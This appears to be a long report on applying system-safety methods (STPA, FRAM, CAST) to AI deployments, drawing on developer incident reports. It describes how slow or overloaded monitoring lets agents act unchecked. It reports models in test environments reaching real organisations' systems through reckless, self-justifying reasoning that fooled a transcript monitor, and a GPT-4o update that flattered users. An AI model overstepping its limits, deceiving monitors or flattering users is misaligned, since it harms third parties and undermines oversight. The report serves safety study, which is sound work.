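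OpenAI's August targets allow 30 minutes to issue an alert after its system picks up concerning activity, and another 30 minutes for the teams to rule out a false alarm. The activity could therefore continue for an hour, or 180 actions at the same pace, even if everyone met the targets. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always take place within a week of the session, which is useful for learning about a model's behaviour but often far too slow to interrupt it.

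A high volume of alerts makes delay worse. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them, and AI systems filter the rest. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts that all needed human attention, reading them at that rate would take 100 weeks. A company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency, but those reviewers would also need to know what to look for.

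These figures are relevant to another hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list, in which only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person. If their wording is taken literally, the monitoring they assumed as a safeguard creates this hazard every day. The company cannot remove the filter, because nobody could read 100,000 transcripts a week, but it can let reviewers see the original sessions and have them check a random sample of those the filter rejected.

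The analysts say oversight must detect and intervene faster than the agent can act. Taken literally, this would mean responding within 20 seconds in the example above. A more practical requirement is that *T* must be shorter than the time an agent needs to cause irreversible harm. If the company cannot meet this requirement, the analysts propose slowing the agent down or holding its output until oversight catches up. Delaying code changes by an hour would give reviewers an hour to check them, but the company would lose some of the speed for which it uses agents.

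An evaluation of the model could estimate how often the model writes harmful code, but it would miss this hazard because it could not measure how long a manager takes to approve a stop. A timed drill on the live system could measure all three parts of the delay.

### FRAM: how ordinary variation combines

FRAM, which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, starts from the observation that work never goes exactly the same way twice. People and machines vary in how quickly and precisely they do each task. Usually one task absorbs the variation in another, but sometimes several variations reinforce each other, which Hollnagel calls resonance.

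To apply the method, an analyst divides the work into functions and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, what it uses up, what regulates it, and its time limits. Two functions are coupled when the output of one supplies an aspect of the other. The analyst then asks what would happen if several coupled functions performed at the poor end of their normal range at once.

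Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. A developer assigns a task to the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether the code joins the codebase, and a monitoring team watches the agent's activity. The other two functions support these four, one by providing computing infrastructure and the other by maintaining policies and permissions.

The decision to accept code is the most exposed because it depends on the developer, the agent, the monitor and the policies. Suppose a hurried developer writes a short request that does not mention security. The agent removes a check it considers redundant and explains why. The reviewer has a long queue and finds the explanation reasonable. The monitor assigns the session a high risk score, but only after the code is merged. A vulnerability gets through even though each of these events would seem ordinary.

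The analysis produced four patterns in which safeguards weaken without any of them failing outright.

#### Safeguards that loosen together

The same policies shape the developer's work, the agent's permissions, code review and monitoring. Over months, staff may add exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision can be sensible, but the same pressures drive them all, such as deadlines and tiredness with false alarms, so the safeguards tend to weaken together.

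Some illustrative arithmetic shows how quickly protection can fall. If three safeguards miss harmful changes at rates *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, and their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

M = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

If each of the three safeguards misses 10% of harmful changes, one in 1,000 gets through. If each miss rate drifts to 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. A manager who checked only one safeguard would see its miss rate double, but the overall risk would have grown eightfold. These figures also assume that the safeguards' misses are independent, which is optimistic. If all three missed exactly the same 20% of harmful changes, 200 in 1,000 would get through.

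Growth in volume can have this effect even if nobody changes a rule. A team with 80 hours a week for code review can spend 30 minutes on each of 160 changes. If agents raise the number to 480, each change gets ten minutes, although the written requirement for human review is the same.

The STECA analysis found no named owner for several policies, and this FRAM pattern suggests how those policies could decay without one. In the FRAM model, safety staff, company leaders and platform or security teams maintain the policies, but this is the analysts' assumption.

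#### An upgrade that outdates the safeguards

A model upgrade can create a gap in monitoring overnight, whereas drift takes months. Staff have tuned the alert thresholds to the old model's behavior. The new model may take on longer tasks or make different mistakes, and a monitor set up to detect the old mistakes will miss some of the new ones. The risk is greatest when employees receive the new model before testing is complete.

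A better score for the new model would not reveal this hazard, and might lead staff to relax review. But this hazard is the easiest of the four patterns to test for. Before the upgrade goes live, the developer could run the old monitor on recorded sessions of the new model and count what the monitor misses.

#### Agent-written code as the standard

Agents read existing code to learn how a company does things. When reviewers accept an agent's code, it becomes part of what the agent reads before its next task. Reviewers and automated checks also judge later changes partly by that code's tests and documentation.

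Suppose an agent often omits a check on who may delete customer records. At first the omission stands out because older code includes the check. After a year, most recent programs lack it, the agent's tests do not require it, and a new employee would reasonably conclude that the company doesn't use it. No single change caused this, so reviewing changes individually is unlikely to reveal it.

The conditions for this pattern already exist. Pistillo and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. That figure shows how much the agent contributes to the standard, but not whether its code has a consistent flaw or whether Anthropic's tests share it.

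#### Reviewers anchored by an explanation

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The agent may mislead the reviewer without intending to, for example by mistakenly describing a security check as unnecessary.

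Pistillo and colleagues offer no experiment on code review to support their claim about anchoring. They cite a trial consistent with it, in which an AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour and people chose that option 86% of the time. They do not report how often people would have chosen it without the agent, so the size of the effect is unclear. If anchoring turns out to be strong, having reviewers read the code before the explanation would help more than hiring more reviewers.

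### From plausible patterns to evidence

Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm any of these hazards with operational data. This limitation affects FRAM most, because analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, and here they had only descriptions of how the work should go. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it covers an agent's honest mistakes but not deliberate attempts to work against its safeguards. The analysts also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves consistently, since an AI agent's work varies about as much as a person's.

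The analysts discarded two candidate patterns. One, in which information leaked as a side effect of other work, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other, in which the control software itself decayed, turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem. Reporting the discarded patterns is helpful because it shows that the analysts did not keep every danger they could think of.

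The researchers used language models in all three methods. For STPA, one model generated about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and another instance grouped them into 35 general ones. For FRAM, a model suggested candidate patterns and links between functions. The researchers warn that using models may have skewed what they considered and that the lists are not complete. The choice of model could have mattered a lot, as it did for Tetteh and colleagues' tool. Different human analysts would probably have produced different lists too.

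The paper concludes that model evaluations would not have found any of its results. This is convincing for missing owners, slow approvals and overloaded reviewers, which are facts about an organisation and would be the same whatever the model's test scores. It is less convincing as a claim about every entry in the analysis, because one of the 22 unsafe control actions is that the agent writes code with security vulnerabilities, which developers can and do test for. The researchers compared the methods by reasoning alone and ran no evaluations alongside their analysis.

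The analysis also does not rank the hazards, because it had no data on their frequency or severity. A developer could supply much of the missing data by recording the time from each alert to a remedy, the number and age of exceptions to its rules, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Repeating these measurements would reveal drift that a single audit cannot. The developer could also periodically plant known flaws in code to check whether reviewers still catch them.

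Publishing all of this could help attackers, so Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far released figures voluntarily, and each company chooses its own measures. An outsider can learn that one company's staff review about 50 cases a week and that another's aim to decide within 30 minutes, but cannot tell which would stop a harmful agent sooner.

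## Accident analysis and missing feedback from deployment

Analysts who work from designs or public documents cannot be sure that the hazards they describe will ever cause harm. In a CAST, the loss has already occurred, so the hazard is certainly real, but the analyst has to reconstruct decisions people made months or years earlier.

### How CAST explains a loss

Walsh and Schulker apply the five steps of CAST to AI. The analyst first assembles the basic information: the loss, the hazard, the safety constraint that the system violated, and the events leading up to the loss. The analyst then draws the control structure, examines each controller's part in the loss, and looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or poor coordination. The last step is to write a program of improvements.

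In the third and most distinctive step, investigators examine each component to find out why its unsafe actions seemed reasonable at the time. Class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list what to record: the component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the reasons for them in context, and the flaws in its process model. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes certified records for systems of several AI agents, describes CAST as deliberately blame-free. This is practical, because if investigators stop at "the operator made a mistake", the next operator will face the same misleading display and may well make the same mistake.

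In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) gives the example of a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance increased the heat when it was already too high and did not respond to alarms, which looks reckless in hindsight. They thought the reactor was warming up too slowly, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They also expected alarms during a restart, and nobody had trained them to carry one out.

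The operators and the plant's designers also believed that ethylbenzene, which they used for warming, could not react with the catalyst in the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated them. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents, though without an explosion, at other Shell plants. The hazard analysts at Moerdijk still relied on the old result, so their process model did not reflect this experience.

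### One hundred AI incidents

Walsh and Schulker first looked for patterns across 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms from deployed AI systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had classified some of the database's entries by type of harm. Walsh and Schulker concentrated on tangible harms (injury, loss or damage) and near misses, and found seven losses and 14 hazards.

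| Common losses | Where they mainly occurred | Common hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury; damage to property | AI systems that move, and some that support medical decisions | The system does not keep a minimum distance from people or objects |
| Loss of freedom; loss of income or benefits | Systems that support social, judicial and workplace decisions | The system imposes a sanction or withholds a benefit |

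They concluded that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and solutions might be. The method makes this result likely, since people considered losses such as death and poverty unacceptable long before AI. The finding is still useful because a hospital or transport company can start from the losses and hazards it already knows and focus on the new ways AI could cause them.

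The 100 incidents are less useful for judging how common each hazard is, because a database of this kind can include only what somebody noticed and reported. People notice a car crash at once, but a patient whom an algorithm passes over for extra care may never know that the care existed. Physical harm may therefore be overrepresented.

CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* applied a different method to the same database and reached a compatible conclusion. It warned that model-based approaches alone could miss failures of human oversight and harms that arise when organisations integrate AI into their work. It also found that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since many of the harmful systems had a single narrow purpose. Both studies are limited by the gaps in the database.

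### A health-risk score that predicted cost

The one incident that Walsh and Schulker analysed in full involved a predictive model, not a language model. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use a commercial algorithm to decide whom to consider. The algorithm calculates a risk score from a year of a patient's insurance claims.

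The developers had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, as a stand-in for medical need. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Closing this gap would have raised the Black share of patients above that threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

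The algorithm did not use race as an input. The disparity arose because Black patients had medical costs averaging $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination.

A simplified calculation shows why accurate predictions did not help. Suppose a patient's needs would cost *N* to treat fully, and the patient's group receives only a share *s* of the care it needs. A perfect predictor of cost gives the score

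R = s × N, so N = R / s

Two patients with the same $10,000 score can need different amounts of care. If the first belongs to a group that receives all the care it needs (*s* = 1), that patient needs $10,000 of care. If the second belongs to a group that receives only 80% of the care it needs, that patient needs $12,500 of care. The algorithm ranks the two equally, although the second needs 25% more care. Predicting cost more accurately would not fix this error, just as following instructions more reliably made the refunds slightly worse.

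### What each controller did and lacked

In Walsh and Schulker's control structure, engineers train the algorithm on past claims and administrators approve or reject its use. The algorithm enrols some patients and refers others to doctors, who decide whether to enrol them. The algorithm and the doctors both receive patients' clinical data.

| Controller | Part in the loss | Why, according to the analysis |
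|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved an algorithm that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | They could not see how it worked and had no feedback on how well it worked in use |
| Engineers | Chose cost as the stand-in | They knew little of the medical and social context, had no better measure, and had no feedback from use |
| Algorithm | Did not assign some patients with complex needs to the program | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
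| Doctors | Did not assign some of these patients either | The algorithm made assignments automatically, doctors trusted it, and they showed a similar bias |

Each decision looks defensible on its own. Cost is easy to measure, and the program was partly meant to save money. The administrators were buying a type of product that the whole industry used. The knowledge that could have exposed the problem was split between the administrators and doctors, who knew about patients' lives, and the engineers, who knew how the algorithm produced its scores.

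One entry in the table is doubtful. The engineers did have access to a better measure, because the manufacturer was later able to count active chronic conditions in its own data, which is the measure Walsh and Schulker recommend. A more accurate entry would be that the engineers had no reason to think they needed it.

The explanations are also less certain than the events. Leveson notes that some of the reasons for management decisions at Moerdijk can only be guessed, because the original investigators did not take a control view and ask people why they made those decisions. Similarly, Walsh and Schulker report no interviews with the engineers, administrators or doctors, so "trusted the model" is a plausible reconstruction rather than testimony. The loss they state, death or injury, is also an inference, because Obermeyer and colleagues measured unequal access to extra care and did not count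 resulting deaths or injuries.

### The feedback that nobody received

Walsh and Schulker found that doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on the algorithm's decisions and performance in use. The first warning came from outside researchers, whereas with a developer's internal coding agent, warnings may arrive too late.

Checking the algorithm's predictions against later claims, the usual kind of feedback, would not have exposed the distortion in the training data, because the claims contained it too. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the engineers would have found the results reassuring.

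Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. Someone would have to break this figure down by race, since an overall average could look normal. The comparison should also include patients who were not enrolled, because they lose out. Obermeyer and colleagues did both when they compared the health of Black and White patients at each level of the score.

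The manufacturer already had the data for such a comparison. After the researchers contacted it, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national dataset and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer therefore lacked only the comparison and someone assigned to make it, which is easier to fix than missing data.

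### A test that favoured the wrong algorithm

In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues showed the effect of that choice by training three new algorithms in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

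| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A tester who scored the algorithms on total cost would rank the first one highest, although it captured the least illness and selected the fewest Black patients. Scoring them on chronic conditions would reverse the order.

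This case fits "passed" better than any of the hazards from the design-stage analyses do. The industry's test targeted the behaviour that caused the harm, ranking patients by risk, and the algorithm did well at predicting cost, which was the test's standard. As far as the published record shows, nobody tested the algorithm against need by race, so that part is "untested". Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not realise that using cost as a stand-in for need concealed it. If they checked whether the algorithm predicted cost equally well for both groups, it would have passed that check too.

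A model evaluation could have found this hazard. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the algorithm's outputs with health records, which is a model test with a better measure of success. Walsh and Schulker's CAST, done about six years later, added an account of who could have caught the problem and what information each of them would have needed. It did not discover the bias or its mechanism.

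### Recommendations and the doctors' own bias

Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

- include subject experts and diverse panels in the design and review of algorithms
- train the model to predict a different outcome, such as the number of active chronic conditions
- collect and publish anonymised results of the algorithm's decisions, so that doctors, administrators and patients can see trends by group
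- try other ways of dividing the work between doctors and the algorithm.

The evidence is strongest for changing the outcome the model predicts. The manufacturer and the researchers tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model as it was. The excess of chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758. Expert review is harder to assess. Concern about bias did not prevent the error, so a review panel would probably need someone who knew that spending understates some patients' needs.

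For the division of work, Walsh and Schulker suggest that the algorithm could give doctors a recommendation, a score or a list of risk factors, or could audit the doctors' decisions. They warn that this would work only if the doctors did not share the algorithm's bias.

Doctors already had more influence than the slides imply. Walsh and Schulker describe the algorithm as automatically enrolling patients above the 97th percentile. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, it only identified them for enrolment, and patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctors for consideration. Only 1.3% of the sample was enrolled, so more than half of the patients above the 97th percentile cannot have been enrolled. Giving doctors a recommendation would therefore have been close to what already happened.

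Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

These figures are consistent with doctors sharing the algorithm's bias, but they don't prove it. Doctors may have deferred to the score, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol. Hiding the score until doctors have made their own judgement could help if they defer to it, but would do little if they underestimate Black patients' needs themselves. In that case, using an algorithm trained to predict health to audit their decisions would be more promising.

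### What carries over to language models

Leveson distinguishes the events of an accident, which are usually unique, from systemic causes such as inadequate feedback, which recur throughout an industry. Kroll and colleagues similarly reject the idea that AI is too novel for established safety methods. On this view, the health case is relevant to language models because of how the organisations were arranged, even though the technology differs.

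The problem of relying on a misleading proxy measure carries over most directly to AI deployments. Suppose the online retailer judges its support model by the share of conversations that end without help from staff. A customer who receives $2 for a $60 pair of shoes, argues with the model and gives up would count as a success. A more capable model might persuade more customers to give up, which would raise its score.

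Restoring the feedback is likely to be harder with a language model. The health algorithm had one purpose and produced one number per patient, and its manufacturer held the diagnoses needed to check that number. A general-purpose language model serves many operators with different aims, and its developer may have a record of a conversation without knowing whether the customer got the right refund afterwards. The model also has no single predicted outcome to replace, so the repair that worked well for the health algorithm has no direct equivalent.

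No CAST of an incident involving a chatbot or language-model agent appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends using CAST after a serious AI incident and reusing any existing STPA of the system, but none of the CAST examples it lists is an AI incident.

Other researchers have counted chatbot incidents without explaining them in this way. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) covers conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two full matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 12 entries represent an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms, because some describe a pattern across many users instead of one event. The increase could reflect more use, more harm or more reporting. A CAST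 analysis of one of these cases would examine which people or programs could have detected that a conversation was becoming dangerous, perhaps over thousands of messages, and what they could have done about it.

Such an analysis needs evidence that outsiders rarely have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes its own framework for tracing the causes of agent incidents, lists three kinds of evidence: logs of the agent's activity, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and usually omit sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

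Better incident reports could supply some of the missing feedback. A form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for how the operator had configured the system, which other systems it interacted with, and which organisational factors may have contributed. The retailer could use it to report the $2 limit to the developer. But reporters are expected to fill in only what they know. An underpaid customer could describe the refund but not the settings page, and a patient whom the health algorithm passed over would not have known of anything to report.

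*AUDITA* proposes recording agents' actions automatically, in a form investigators could use both to learn from an incident and to assign liability. These purposes could conflict, because CAST depends on people explaining why a decision seemed right to them, and an engineer who expects an explanation to become evidence in a lawsuit has a reason to say less.

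## What developers' own incident reports show about configuration and testing

Developers sometimes publish an explanation after one of their models or products goes wrong. These reports don't use STAMP and rarely describe a control structure, but they draw on logs, test results and colleagues' accounts that outside analysts lack. They can therefore help check whether hazards identified by analysis also occur in practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have described four sets of incidents in enough detail for this check. The sorting of these incidents into hazard classes and kinds of miss is a later interpretation, not the developers' own, and parts of it are open to dispute.

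### A test environment with an open internet connection

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems to decide what safeguards they need. In one common test, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find a hidden piece of text on a simulated network. Irregular, a security company, builds such exercises for Anthropic and other developers. In seven runs of Irregular's exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had stated in the prompt that the model had no internet access, but the machines the model used were connected to the internet.

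| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest incident occurs, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents occurs |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to review 141,006 past runs and stops its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
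| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident among transcripts that its first search missed |
| August 31 | Anthropic publishes its repairs |
| September 9 | Anthropic publishes an assessment of the models' behaviour |

The configuration error was a mismatch between the prompt, which told the model it had no internet access, and the environment, which had an open connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection. Either setting could have been right on its own, since some exercises need controlled internet access to be realistic, as Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out, and the prompt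 would have been accurate in a sealed exercise. The mismatch was more dangerous because the prompts set no limits on where the model could search and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. This is operator misconfiguration, although two companies shared the operator's role.

Feedback could have exposed the error before any harm occurred, but neither company had arranged for it. Anthropic had relied largely on the environment being configured correctly. It acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Testing the connection would have been much more effective, because the connection was open whether or not a model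 misused it.

A live alert would also have come early enough to help. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the run that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action, and the main harm began at about its 1,400th. Irregular cautions that ordinary monitoring tools struggle with these exercises because a model doing the exercise properly also looks like an attacker. An alert for any unexpected internet connection would largely avoid that problem.

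In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models' written reasoning mostly described the real systems as simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic later withdrew this reading and identified two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, while an internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

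Anthropic tested the change of view by replaying the Mythos 5 run from chosen points with edited evidence. In replays that started just before the model committed to its harmful plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan, though in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. A wrong process model therefore explains only part of what happened.

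No test of the model could have revealed the open connection. The model's behaviour was "untested" because Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and because a model that called the test simulated was correct. They still show that a model evaluation could have detected the behaviour before release.

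The repairs cover all three problems.

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the environment disagreed | Testers must confirm that the environment is sealed before each evaluation and state in the prompt what is in scope; Irregular plans to document each exercise's assumptions with its customers |
| Nobody saw the models reach the internet | Live monitors block the action, end the run and alert a person |
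| The models discounted evidence and took risks | Anthropic is expanding its alignment training and has added the new scenarios to its pre-release tests |

Anthropic also asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if a misconfigured environment makes the claim false.

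One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run. It flagged about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed from the transcripts. Because of that reasoning, the monitor had concluded that nothing was real. This is a practical example of the distorted feedback that Barrett and colleagues list as a possible cause of losing control.

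Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept that some tasks are impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within normal variation, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the training a mistake.

### An update that users preferred

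User preference helped a flawed model pass testing at OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so users had a great many conversations with the flawed version in those few days.

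OpenAI had run several kinds of check before the release.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of skills, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test, which compares versions with a small group of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
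| Safety evaluations | These mostly looked for harm that malicious users could cause |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial but may have combined badly. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

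Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and newer signals score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. If the newer signals have a combined weight of *w*, the frank answer's advantage is

A = 0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w = 0.2 − 0.5w

Adding one signal with a weight of 0.25 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.075. Adding a second with the same weight puts it behind by 0.05, so training begins to reward flattery. Testing either signal alone would not have revealed the problem. If OpenAI's assessment is right, this is a case of acceptable parts interacting unsafely, although the parts were components of training rather than tools or teams.

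OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had research under way on related problems, but it had not turned any of that work into a release test. Gringras's benchmarks show that such tests are feasible. The A/B test did capture users' reactions to the model's manner, but the result favored the sycophantic model because people often like being agreed with. The actuaries' evaluation of the health-risk algorithm had the same problem, because grading the algorithm on cost also rewarded its fault.

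The people deciding on the release knew about the testers' unease and weighed it against favourable numbers. They went ahead because users had responded well.

OpenAI's main fix was to widen the grounds for blocking a release. Safety evaluations could already block one, but OpenAI had used measures of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It promised to treat problems with these behaviours, or with personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is testers' impressions and A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy evaluations, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. The weak point is that testers' impressions have no threshold, so someone must still decide how much "slightly off" should count when the metrics look good and the release is ready.

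### Three faults in serving a model

Answers can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip to answer users' requests. In August and September 2025, three faults in this serving system degraded some of Claude's answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of them.

| Fault | Main dates | What happened | Closest hazard class |
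|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 to September 4 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Misconfiguration |
| Corrupted output | August 25 to September 2 | A wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens (words or parts of words) probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer | Misconfiguration |
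| Dropped tokens | August 25 to September 12 | The software that selects likely next tokens sometimes discarded the likeliest one | Interface fault |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and by August 31 the share had reached 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

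The dropped tokens were linked to an earlier problem with number formats. Claude computes the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024 and removed it the following August, believing that they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper flaw in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens.

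Anthropic was testing its models throughout. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company conceded that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging makes a rare fault harder still to see. If a fault affects a share *s* of requests and lowers the pass rate on those requests by *d*, the overall pass rate falls by

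D = s × d

Suppose that *d* is 30 percentage points. At the original 0.8%, the overall drop is 0.24 points. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with a pass rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a tester couldn't distinguish the drop from sampling error. The tester would need about 110,000 questions for the drop to be twice the standard error. At the peak of 16%, the drop would be 4.8 points, which a tester should be able to detect with 1,000 questions, but only if the test requests took the same route as users' requests.

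Users were better placed to notice the faults because the routing was "sticky". If a person's first message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Most people got normal answers, while a few got a whole conversation of bad ones. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. It had resolved two of the faults by September 9, five weeks after the first began.

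Several things slowed the diagnosis. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outsiders also pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms. The fault that dropped tokens appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody could readily connect them with that day's traffic change.

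Privacy rules were another obstacle because they limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported. The rules protected customers' privacy but also made it harder for engineers to learn about other problems customers were having. Removing the rules would be a poor fix, and Anthropic said it would instead build tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy.

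Model evaluations could not have caught the routing error, because the model itself was sound and the fault lay in where requests were sent. The other two faults are harder to classify. Both lowered answer quality, which the evaluations did measure, so "passed" fits any test that ran on the faulty servers. Tests that ran elsewhere could not have detected either fault.

Anthropic fixed the routing, corrected the server setting and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones and committed to running evaluations continuously on the live service.

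### The problem returns in the product

The 2025 repairs focused on the servers. In early March 2026, users again began to report that Claude was giving worse answers. The servers were working this time, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. In its tests, the lower setting had produced slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests may well have been accurate, but users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

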